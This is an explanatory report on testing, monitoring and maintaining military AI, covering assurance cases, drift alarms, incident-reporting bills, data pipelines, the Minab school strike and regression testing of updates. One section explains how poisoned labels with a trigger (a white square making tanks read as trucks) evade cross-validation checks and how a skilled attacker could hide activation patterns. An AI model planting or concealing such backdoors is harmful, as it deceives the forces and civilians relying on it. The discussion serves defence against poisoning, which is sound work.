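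The navy could add evidence, such as pictures of its own ships after crews have altered their outlines. It could also narrow the claim to peacetime patrols, which would make the argument sounder but leave a commander with no assured system on the first day of a war. Or it could keep the wider scope and forbid crews to attack on the basis of a label alone. The argument would then rely much more on the third row, so the crew trial would have to include disguised ships and wrong labels.

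An assurance case makes such gaps easier to find, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no required level of performance or risk, and leave developers to set the criteria by which others will judge the system. Developers want their system approved, so they have a reason to choose evidence that favours it. A case can also look stronger than it is. If the four claims above were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%.

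### Spending effort where the risk is

*Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon list the characteristics of AI that make a system unusually hard to test or maintain. The Pentagon would then use the list to find the projects that need extra money and oversight early. This would spare familiar kinds of automation from extra scrutiny. It would also catch "hidden AI", which users and testers don't know is there, especially if contracts made suppliers disclose which parts use AI.

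The two approaches fit together fairly well, because CNAS offers a way to decide which systems deserve a detailed case and Kapusta's framework offers a way to write one. CNAS also proposes that the Pentagon supply testers and contractors with shared, validated simulation tools, which would spread the cost of validation across many programmes. Neither publication specifies a number of trials. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing likewise bases the amount of testing on risk, which is sensible but gives a rushed programme a lot of discretion over how much to test.

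CNAS recommends revising test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, which would make more testing possible. Many of the current rules assume a crew on board. An uncrewed vehicle may still be expensive, and it can hurt people nearby, but testers can push it closer to failure than a crewed one. They would probably learn more from a few crashes on an empty range than from hundreds of cautious flights.

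### Fielding a system before the proof is complete

The strict standard leaves troops without a useful system while testers collect evidence. Some of that evidence could also go out of date, because if testers spent ten years collecting pictures of ships, some of the ships would have new masts or be out of service by the end.

Testing whether crews do better with the software than without it takes much less time. Suppose crews identify 85% of ships by eye, and the navy hopes they will identify 92% with the software. About 320 sightings with the software and 320 without would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 sightings a day, the trial would take about a month. It would help show whether these crews are better off with the software, but not whether the model is 99% reliable in every condition. Early use would also produce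 realistic data that no laboratory has.

Militaries need to field AI systems quickly, but they can also be tempted to rush. Schmidt and Guertin report that the Pentagon's Replicator programme awarded contracts for drone prototypes in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes, and warn that testing has not kept pace. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said when CNAS launched its report that it was "risky" to rush systems into service for fear of losing to China, because troops would then discover the faults on the battlefield.

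The case for early fielding is good when users can check the software's output and reverse a mistake, as when a crew compares a label with its own view of a ship. The case is much weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets. The risk that the same fault will affect every squadron is also a reason to start with one, even after a successful trial, and to let the others keep their existing methods until the first has used the software in varied conditions.

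## How can a military tell that a fielded system is getting worse?

Fielding a system with one squadron first helps only if the navy can tell how well it performs there. In peacetime, the navy has few outputs from the system to check and few correct answers to compare them with. A mine detector may search the seabed for years without passing over a hostile mine, and a targeting system has no enemy to target. The work a system does in peacetime, such as labelling merchant ships, may be much easier than its wartime task.

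The correct answers needed to check a system's output also tend to arrive late. A patrol crew may not learn what ship it photographed until the ship enters port three weeks later, if at all. Missed targets, such as an undetected launcher, are the hardest errors to discover because they usually leave no sign that anyone should look again, whereas a false alarm gives an analyst something to examine.

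### Where the right answers come from

One way to check a fielded system is to score its detections during exercises. An army knows from GPS records where its own vehicles were, so it can mark every detection right or wrong. But most exercises use friendly equipment on familiar ground, so a good score is weak evidence that the software can recognize a rival's newest tank.

Staged targets give testers more control. A navy can lay twelve inert mines at recorded positions, without telling the search crew, and then count how many the software misses. But the test is less reliable if the imitations are poor, and a mock-up of a weapon that nobody has seen up close may be inaccurate in ways that affect the model's performance.

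A cheaper method is to slip stored pictures into the live feed, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. The stored pictures can show whether a crew still checks the software's answers. They can't reveal drift in a model whose parameters stay fixed, because its answers to old pictures don't change. Repeating old questions is more useful with a language model that runs on a company's own computers, since the company may have changed the model.

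Analysts can also check real outputs afterwards against port records, radio transponders or sharper images. Only this method measures performance on the system's actual work, but it can overstate that performance because analysts again have to leave out the ships they can't identify. Analysts who can see the software's label may also tend to agree with it, so they should not see it until they have decided.

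Later checking is also a poor way to count missed targets when targets are rare. If 0.2% of objects are targets, as in the earlier war-zone example, analysts would have to examine about 125,000 randomly chosen objects to find 250 targets. Staged targets are far more practical.

### Checking a sample

Suppose that the ship-recognition software was 90% accurate when the navy fielded it, and that analysts now check 100 of its recent labels. Even if nothing has changed, chance will move the score up or down. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of that movement, is

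√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A score of 86 out of 100 is therefore weak evidence of a decline.

To choose a sample size, the navy has to decide how small a fall it wants to notice, how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real fall. If it wants to notice a fall to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall, it needs

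n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

checked labels. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The navy would raise the alarm if the score fell below about 87%. With only 100 labels and the same 5% risk, it would miss a fall to 85% about half the time.

Small declines take much longer to find than large ones. The last column below assumes that analysts can confirm five ships a day.

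| Fall in accuracy | Labels to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 70 | 2 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | 7 weeks |
| 90% to 88% | about 1,470 | 10 months |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the original 90% is exact. If it came from a test of limited size, it is uncertain too, and noticing a fall to 85% would take about 540 labels in the original test and another 540 now. Repeated pictures of the same ship also provide less information than pictures of different ships, as in testing before fielding.

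Average accuracy can hide a much larger fall in one region. For *WILDS*, a 2021 collection of tests for distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on satellite images from before 2013 to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use. It was right about 60% of the time on new images from the same years, 53% on images from 2016 onwards, and only 32% on the later images of Africa. A navy that wants to catch such a decline has to check enough labels in each region, which multiplies the work.

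### An alarm that accumulates evidence

A navy that repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the software stays the same. Testing each month separately also ignores evidence from earlier months. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps that evidence in a running total. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories.

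For the ship software, an analyst could keep a running total that goes up 7 points for every wrong label and down 1 for every right one, but never below zero. At 90% accuracy, the average change per label is 0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.2, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 85%, the average change is +0.2, so the total tends to climb. The navy investigates when the total reaches a level it set beforehand.

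That level sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table gives approximate averages, again assuming five checked labels a day and a starting total of zero.

| Alarm level | Time to a false alarm at 90% accuracy | Delay after a fall to 85% | Delay after a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 weeks | 17 days | 6 days |
| 50 | 11 months | 5 weeks | 10 days |
| 80 | 6½ years | 9 weeks | 16 days |

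A level of 50 looks reasonable for one model, but an office that watched 40 models this way would get a false alarm about every eight days. People who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not take the next alarm seriously. If analysts respond to an alarm only by checking another hundred labels, a false one wastes little work and the navy can set a lower level. It might also lower the level during a crisis, when a five-week delay could be too long.

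Choosing a different level does not make up for having too few right answers. If analysts could confirm only one ship a day instead of five, all the times in the table would be five times as long.

### Comparing new inputs with the training data

A military can check a system's inputs as soon as they arrive, without waiting for an analyst to identify what they show. A navy, for example, can compare its new pictures with the training pictures to see whether they still look similar.

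One common measure is the population stability index. Engineers sort the inputs into groups and compare each group's share of the training data, p, with its share of recent data, q:

index = sum over all groups of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Each group whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the index, so the index is zero only when no share has changed. Suppose the ships in the training pictures were mostly near the aircraft, but recent patrols have flown farther from ships.

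| Distance | Training share | Recent share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 60% | 40% | 0.081 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Far | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

By custom, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means major change, so 0.23 is near the top of the moderate range. The custom comes from credit scoring, where banks check whether new applicants resemble the people whose data they used to build their scoring formula. The limits aren't based on how much accuracy a model loses, and there is no particular reason to expect them to suit pictures of ships.

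The limits also don't vary with the amount of data. If a navy sorts 200 recent pictures into 20 equally common groups, chance alone will push the index above 0.1 around 40% of the time, even with a very large training set. With 10,000 pictures in three groups, an index of 0.001 would be too large to attribute to chance, though probably too small to matter. A programme would do better to set its own limits by calculating the index for past periods in which it knows how the model performed.

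### Why changed inputs may not mean worse answers

An index of 0.23 can accompany either a fall or a rise in accuracy. Suppose the software is right on 94% of near ships, 88% of those at medium distance and 72% of far ones. Moving from the training mix to the new mix lowers its overall accuracy from 90% to 86.4%. If the three groups were instead night, dusk and day, with accuracies of 88%, 92% and 96%, the same change in shares would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 91.4%.

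Performance can also collapse while the index stays at zero. If a rival fits its frigates with new masts, the ships may appear at the same distances and in the same light as before, so an index based on distance or light won't change. The same is true when a warship starts to use a merchant ship's radar.

Engineers can catch some of these changes by comparing more informative features. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton altered standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in many ways, then compared methods of detecting the alterations. Comparing a trained classifier's outputs on the old and new pictures worked best overall. For example, a sudden rise in the share of ships that the software labels "merchant" would be worth investigating, though it could mean either that the software has begun to mislabel frigates or that more merchant ships are at sea.

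Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues went further in 2022 and tried to estimate accuracy without new labels, using the model's confidence in its answers. If the model was right on 90% of its test pictures, engineers find the confidence level that it exceeded on 90% of them. If it exceeds that level on only 80% of new pictures, they estimate that its accuracy has fallen to 80%. In the experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

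The same researchers also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift without assumptions about what has changed. For example, a monitor that relied on the confidence of the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have given no warning. None of these experiments used military images or an opponent trying to avoid detection, so they probably overstate how well the methods would work in defence.

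The two approaches are most useful together. Analysts can use a change in inputs to decide within days which pictures to check first, and then use the checked labels to establish whether accuracy has fallen. They should still check some pictures at random, because otherwise they will find only the problems that the input monitor can detect.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI divides the work between programme managers and testers. The programme manager must write a maintenance plan with criteria that will trigger new operational tests and reports on the system's performance after fielding. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. It must also list the measurements that testers will need to repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change.

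Test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift" and record unexpected results from the field. They must also support monitoring tools, such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version.

The manual covers the right subjects but leaves almost all the difficult decisions to each programme. It doesn't define data drift in its glossary, say how quickly detection must happen to count as "timely", or set a minimum score or a number of outputs to check. Some freedom is sensible, since a mine detector and a tool for sorting reports need different plans. But a programme could probably satisfy the wording by tracking the brightness of its pictures, without ever checking whether a label was right.

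A useful plan for the ship software would be much more specific. It might require analysts to check five labels a day without seeing the software's answer, set an alarm level of 50, and add a staged trial every six months to count missed ships. It would also name the officer who must act on an alarm and the number of days allowed. Readers could then work out from the figures above that a fall to 85% would typically go unnoticed for five weeks, and decide whether that was acceptable.

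Programmes need to plan how they will detect degradation before they sign a contract, because nobody can check outputs that the system never stored. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), of MITRE, a nonprofit that supports the Pentagon's developmental testing office, offer a checklist for this stage in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*. It covers whether a system's requirements specify activity logs, monitoring procedures that show when to retrain, and a way for users to correct the model and report faults. They presented it as a proposal and were still looking for partners to test it, so there is no evidence yet that programmes that score well on it detect problems sooner.

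Language models, which the manual doesn't cover, are also harder to monitor, because a text can have more than one correct summary. An analyst may need an hour to check one brief against its sources, compared with a minute or two to check a picture of a ship.

### Reporting incidents

People who use a system every day can report failures that no monitoring plan anticipated. If several units report to one office, its staff may also notice that scattered accidents have a common cause. Nobody noticed the common cause in Kwik's hypothetical case of the drones and the local clothing.

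In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee included a "centralized incident reporting repository" in its draft of the annual defence bill (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Reports of near misses are especially valuable in peacetime, when a targeting system can make a serious mistake without anyone being hurt.

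A House subcommittee had drafted its own scheme in May. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include an event in which an AI system:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits;
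- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

An official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For the most serious reports, the department would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system. The draft would also protect people who report in good faith, including contractors, from retaliation, and would require annual reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, listed the programme among the House bill's main technology provisions.

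The protection for contractors seems especially important, since a company's engineers may be the first to notice a fault and have the most to lose by admitting it. The rule about confirming fixes is the draft's strongest feature, because it would make reports lead to action instead of only being recorded in a database. The rule might also discourage officials who badly want to keep using a system from putting its faults in the most serious group.

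Neither scheme would detect gradual drift well. If a crew sees 20 ships a day and the software's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, wrong labels rise from about two a day to three. Few people would notice this, let alone report it. The number of reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how much people use a system. The number of Maven users roughly doubled in the months before September 2026, so reports about it might have doubled too, even if the software had stayed the same. The House draft calls for an annual count of reports but not a measure of use.

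Progress on the bill has been slow. The Senate committee sent its version, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of opening debate, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had got no further than the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

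Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not settled all their differences. Neither incident scheme was law at that point, and the final act could change or drop the drafts from May and June. The Defense Department can start collecting incident reports without waiting for Congress, although a law would make it harder for a later secretary to stop.

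## How are the data behind the system kept up to date?

If monitoring shows that the ship software has begun to mislabel a rival's altered frigates, developers need new pictures of those frigates to fix it. The pictures come through a data pipeline, the series of steps that collects, labels, checks, stores and delivers them. A navy that starts building this pipeline only after monitoring finds the error may wait months for the fix.

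Many systems also look up reference data while they run, such as a database that lists the purpose of each building in a country. Correcting a database record takes effect at the next lookup, whereas correcting a wrong label in a training set makes no difference until developers retrain the model, because the label has already shaped the model's parameters. Until someone corrects the record, everyone who looks it up gets the same wrong answer. A better image model can't make up for this, because it may outline a building perfectly while the database wrongly describes it as a naval depot.

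### From the camera to the training set

Data collection often fails because nobody keeps the recordings, as on the P-8 patrol aircraft, where the Navy wiped the hard drives after every mission. Recording equipment takes up space, adds weight and uses electrical power (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*), so designers have a reason to leave it out. The aircraft also has to save the time and its position with each picture, or analysts may never identify the ship in it.

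Labelling usually falls behind. If a squadron saves 2,000 pictures a day and its analyst labels 400, four-fifths of the collection is useless for supervised learning. The analyst can start with pictures from new places and those where the crew disagreed with the software, but the labels also have to be consistent. Suppose two analysts sort the same pictures into warships and merchant ships. They agree on 90% of them, and each calls 90% of them merchant ships. Two people who guessed in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

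(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The analysts' agreement improves on guessing by less than half of the possible amount. When one analyst calls a ship a warship, the other calls it a merchant ship half the time.

Quality checks remove damaged files, convert the rest to a common format and screen for duplicates. Near-duplicates are easy to miss. One pass over a ship may produce 200 almost identical frames. If developers divide these at random between training and testing, the model will score well on that ship because it was trained on nearly the same images. They should divide the collection by ship or by flight instead.

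Records of where data came from tend to get lost when people change jobs. A navy needs those records if it learns that one camera was out of focus for three months and has to find every picture that camera took. Similarly, if somebody corrects labels in the only copy of a dataset, nobody can reconstruct what the fielded model was trained on. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, 5000.101, tells testers to trace such changes through "data and model versioning". In practice, this means freezing each version of a dataset and listing the models that developers trained on it.

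Secure storage can keep data from the developers who need them. A photograph of a harmless subject, such as a ship, may still be secret because it reveals how well the camera works, so it may be stored on a network that the developers cannot access. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that the Pentagon planned national computing centres where it could train its largest models on classified data.

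At delivery, developers receive the training data, while testers keep their withheld test set. The usual problem is that a contractor owns the data. A contract that lets testers see the training data may not let the government give that data to another company. A navy that might want to change suppliers should buy that right too, preferably before it depends on the first supplier.

### Screening out wrong and poisoned labels

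Most wrong labels are honest mistakes. To find them, developers can divide a collection of labeled pictures into five parts, train a model on four of them and have it label the fifth. They repeat this until every picture has a label from a model that never saw it in training. Analysts then re-examine the pictures where the model confidently disagrees with the original label. Suppose 300 of 10,000 pictures have wrong labels, and the method flags 80% of those and 2% of the correctly labeled pictures. Analysts would re-examine 434 pictures and find 240 errors. If they chose 434 pictures at random, they would find about 13.

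Deliberate poisoning can pass this check because the false labels are consistent. In the earlier example of tanks with a white square, each of the five models will have learned from other pictures that the square means "truck", so the models' predictions may match the attacker's false labels.

If an attacker puts a false label on a picture of a tank, an analyst who looks at the picture will still see a tank. Analysts should therefore relabel a random sample of pictures without seeing the existing labels. If the attacker has added 50 falsely labeled pictures to a collection of 10,000, analysts who relabel 600 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single false label could be a mistake, so analysts who find one should also check other pictures from the same source.

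Engineers can also examine the model's intermediate calculations. The model may give the same answer for tanks with white squares as for real trucks, but the patterns in these calculations may differ, so the pictures labelled "truck" split into two groups. A skilled attacker who expects this check can try to make the patterns overlap.

A record made when the data are collected can reveal later tampering. When the aircraft lands, a computer can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The navy recalculates the codes before training the system and investigates any that differ. Comparing codes doesn't help if the picture was misleading from the start, for instance because a rival staged the scene.

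Poisoned data is much easier to keep out than to remove. Jordan and Sparrow warn that the effect of corrupted data on a model is difficult to trace. Deleting a bad picture from the training data does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, so developers normally have to retrain from a clean version.

Screening can also remove useful data. A frigate with a new mast looks unusual compared with older pictures, so a program that automatically deletes unusual pictures would discard the ones the navy most needs. Having the program flag them and letting people decide whether to keep them is safer. Manual 5000.101 doesn't prescribe a screening method.

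### Getting wartime data in peacetime

Exercises provide some of the most realistic recordings a force can make for itself. GPS logs make these recordings cheap to label, but most of the equipment in them is friendly. According to Stanley, Ender's Foundry, a Pentagon project to simulate combat and develop new tactics, uses data from live exercises.

Recordings from earlier wars show real enemies, but not necessarily the kind a system will face next. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January lists two decades of operational data among America's advantages over its rivals. American forces spent most of those decades fighting insurgents, who had no frigates and few air defences. Maven's poor results when it moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines suggest that such data may not transfer well even to another place with similar targets.

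To make synthetic data, engineers build a three-dimensional model of an object such as a frigate and have a computer draw it in haze, at dusk and from every angle, or they use a generative model to produce pictures. When a program draws the scene, the labels are exact because the program itself places each object there.

A model trained on synthetic pictures may learn to recognise signs that a picture is synthetic instead of the ship it shows. Suppose every picture of the new frigate is synthetic and every picture of other ships is real. The model could score perfectly by treating slightly artificial-looking water as the sign of a frigate, then miss the real one. Developers can reduce this risk by adding synthetic pictures of the other ships. Testers also need some real pictures, since a test set generated by the same program would contain the same artificial water. Manual 5000.101 allows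 synthetic data even in the independent test dataset, but test plans must identify which data are real and which are synthetic.

Ukraine has recordings from a current war against a large army. OCHI, a Ukrainian system, gathers video from drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its combat data. In March he announced that access was opening and described a collection of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners would train their models on a Ukrainian platform without direct access to the sensitive databases.

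Those terms protect Ukraine's secrets, but they limit what an ally can check. If the ally can take away only a trained model, its own testers can't inspect the labels or search for poisoned images, and it will need Ukraine's permission each time it wants to retrain on the data. The images are probably most valuable to armies that expect to fight Russia on land, and would be much less useful to a navy that expects to face Chinese destroyers. In the statement, Stanley describes shared digital systems for assistance to Ukraine but doesn't say whether the United States has trained any models on Ukrainian battlefield data.

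### What the Pentagon has ordered

Manual 5000.101 requires each programme manager to develop and carry out a long-term plan for sustaining an AI system. The plan must include "the feasibility of developing data pipelines" to update the AI as missions change. This requirement is weak if read literally, because a manager could study the idea, conclude that there is no money for it and still comply. Other passages are firmer, requiring a programme to document how it will keep its data pipeline updated and the manager to provide the infrastructure needed to retrain and test models.

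The January 2026 strategy deals with access to data across the whole department. Its main orders are:

- Every military department and component must keep a catalogue of its data and of how to get access to them, at all levels of classification, and deliver the current version within 30 days.
- Intelligence data must receive "parallel treatment" on the same timetable.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines.
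- Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

The strategy also tells managers to require documented interfaces, so that another company can connect to a system without the main contractor's help. This should reduce contractors' control over data, although an interface doesn't give the government ownership of the labels.

There is little public evidence of how well the department has carried out these orders. The requirement for catalogues dates from a memorandum of May 2021, and having to repeat it almost five years later suggests that compliance had been patchy. Stanley's statement, made three months after the deadline, doesn't say how many catalogues had arrived or how many requests officials had refused.

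Stanley did report some progress. He said his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence to Maven and met requests from US Central Command for commercial data in under 24 hours, and that daily AI data consumption had risen eightfold. But he runs the office that has to enforce the orders, so he has an interest in presenting them as a success. His figures measure speed and volume, not the age of the data, which was the problem in Minab.

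### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. By 2016, the school had its own entrance and a wall separating it from the Revolutionary Guard base next to it.

The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November, but the evidence of American responsibility is strong. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images and verified videos to identify a precision strike at about the time of attacks on the base, and reported that a preliminary military inquiry also indicated American responsibility. Israel denied any role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand.

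Press reports consistently blame outdated intelligence. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used old information. In the most detailed account, from the Los Angeles Times as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Other people later reviewed the building several times without updating its record. All these reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

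The reports differ on whether the military missed the warnings or ignored them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN, says the military disregarded warnings and analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. According to The Decoder, the 2019 note never reached commanders. Linking two databases would help with a lost note, but not with a warning that someone read and ignored.

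The age of the satellite pictures probably isn't the whole explanation either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall had been standing for at least three years by then. If both dates are right, even the old pictures showed that the school was separate, and the failure was that nobody updated the record.

### What part did AI play?

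Officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

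Other reports give AI a larger role in the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. The headline overstates this finding by blaming only the AI system. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target.

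These accounts can all be true. If Maven recommended the building as a target because a record listed it as a naval facility, the software worked as its makers intended, even though the building was a school. Whether that counts as an AI failure depends on whether targeting software should check how old its information is.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems amplify existing failures, though they may not have created the faulty intelligence in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

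The argument is plausible but unproven for this strike, because slower planners using the same database could also have chosen the school. To settle the question, investigators would have to publish what Maven displayed about the site, whether it showed the date of the record, and how long anyone spent reviewing it. They would also have to say whether the command used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school.

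This checking belongs in peacetime because of the number of targets involved. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare each record with a recent picture, 1,000 records would take 500 hours. Finishing that work on the first day would have required dozens of analysts, but three or four could have done it in the month before.

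### Keeping a target database current

The official target records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that the database was more than 20 years old, depended heavily on manual updates and could not use machine learning. Hundreds of other military systems drew on it, so one stale record could reach many users. The agency planned no significant upgrades because it was building a replacement called MARS.

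MARS has been late. In November 2023 the agency's director expected it to be fully operational in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Eleven months later, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported the delay. The head of the programme later gave the date as early 2026, which is about when the war began. MIDB was to close after that date, according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*.

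GAO's one recommendation in 2020 was that the agency plan how to involve the system's users in its design. GAO closed it as implemented after the agency issued a plan in June 2021. That is evidence of better consultation, but it doesn't show whether the records were accurate.

The new database, MARS, should handle more kinds of information with less manual work, which might help to connect a note like the one from 2019 with the right building. But it won't by itself correct a wrong record that the agency copies into it without checking. The January strategy has a similar limitation. Its deadline for opening up intelligence data fell 20 days before the strike, but a catalogue that lists two databases doesn't compare their records on a particular building.

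If 1% of the sites on a list changed use each year and nobody revised the list, nearly 10% of the records would be wrong after ten years. An agency could give each record an expiry date, after which targeting software would not propose the site until an analyst had checked the record against a recent image. Analysts could check schools, hospitals and sites close to homes more often than isolated runways.

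Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have caught the error in Minab, because the school had its own website. But an enemy could abuse it by marking a missile depot as a school, so the software should refer mismatches to an analyst rather than remove sites from the target list itself.

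## How are updated models checked and released?

New pictures improve a model in the field only after developers have retrained it and someone has approved the new version to replace the old one. Retraining can adjust every parameter, including those behind answers that used to be right, so a model that has just learned to recognise a rival's altered frigates may have become worse at recognising tankers. Ordinary software repairs mostly avoid this risk because an engineer can correct one line of code and leave the others alone.

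### From retraining to release

Suppose an army's drones use a model to label vehicles, and the enemy brings in a new truck. Developers collect pictures of the truck and mix them with a large share of the old training pictures. Without the old pictures, training would not correct the model when it began to forget what ambulances look like. The developers also record which dataset they used to train the new version and keep an unchanged copy of the previous version.

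Testers then run the regression tests. These should cover everything the previous version could do and include a case for each fault fixed since fielding, because retraining can bring an old fault back. Testers need to run the tests on the drone's own computer, with the compressed model that crews will use. They then compare the two versions' scores for each category of vehicle.

Next, one or two units try the new version. At first it can run in the background, labelling the same live video as the old version without showing the crew its labels. If no serious problems appear, the crew starts to use it. The trial is good for finding faults that can't be found by testing on stored pictures, such as labels that arrive too late or software that drains the battery. Rare errors are harder to find this way. If one sighting in 200 triggers a fault and the unit sees 20 vehicles a day, the trial must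 last about a month to have a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once.

The army can then release the new version to other units in stages, with a note on what has improved and what has become worse. Crews who have used the old version for a year know where it makes mistakes and check those cases. They may miss the new version's mistakes if these occur in different cases, even if there are fewer of them.

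To keep the old version ready, the military has to save the model and any surrounding software it needs, and technicians have to practise switching back. Switching back also restores the old model's weakness, so the drones would again mislabel the new truck. Commanders need to know this before they choose a version.

### Why an overall score is not enough

Suppose the army tests both versions on the same 900 ordinary vehicles and 100 ambulances.

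| | Other vehicles (900) | Ambulances (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| New version right | 846 (94%) | 70 (70%) | 916 (91.6%) |
| Wrong before, right now | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Right before, wrong now | 14 | 22 | 36 |

The update raises the overall share of correct labels from 90% to 91.6%, but it also raises the number of mislabelled ambulances from 10 to 30. The law of war protects ambulances, so an army might reasonably reject the update.

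The improvement in the overall score also depends on ambulances being fairly rare. The new version's accuracy is 94 − 24a per cent, where a is the share of vehicles that are ambulances, so it falls below the old version's 90% when more than one vehicle in six is an ambulance. Near a field hospital where 40% of vehicles are ambulances, the new version would be right only 84.4% of the time.

The last two rows of the table are the most useful for finding the cause. Only 88 of the 1,000 answers changed between right and wrong, so an analyst can look at all of those pictures. The 22 newly mislabelled ambulances might all have a box-shaped body like the new truck's, in which case developers would know what pictures to add. Comparing answers also saves work during the background trial. Analysts can concentrate on the vehicles that the two versions label differently, since only those can show which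 version is better. They still have to check some of the agreements at random, because both versions may be wrong.

A rule that no category may get worse would block many good updates. If testers compare 20 categories, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to decline by luck, a harmless update has a 64% chance of appearing to decline in at least one. It makes more sense to name in advance the few categories that must not decline, such as ambulances and the army's own vehicles, and allow a small tolerance for the rest. Testers can recheck an apparent decline on new pictures. These checks can't detect a decline in a category that nobody has labelled. If the test set labels ambulances as "trucks", the results won't show the fall to 70%.

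Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to score one percentage point lower than the version before it, ten updates can lower the score by ten points without any of them failing a test. Testers should therefore also compare each new version with the one that officials originally approved.

### When a change needs new approval

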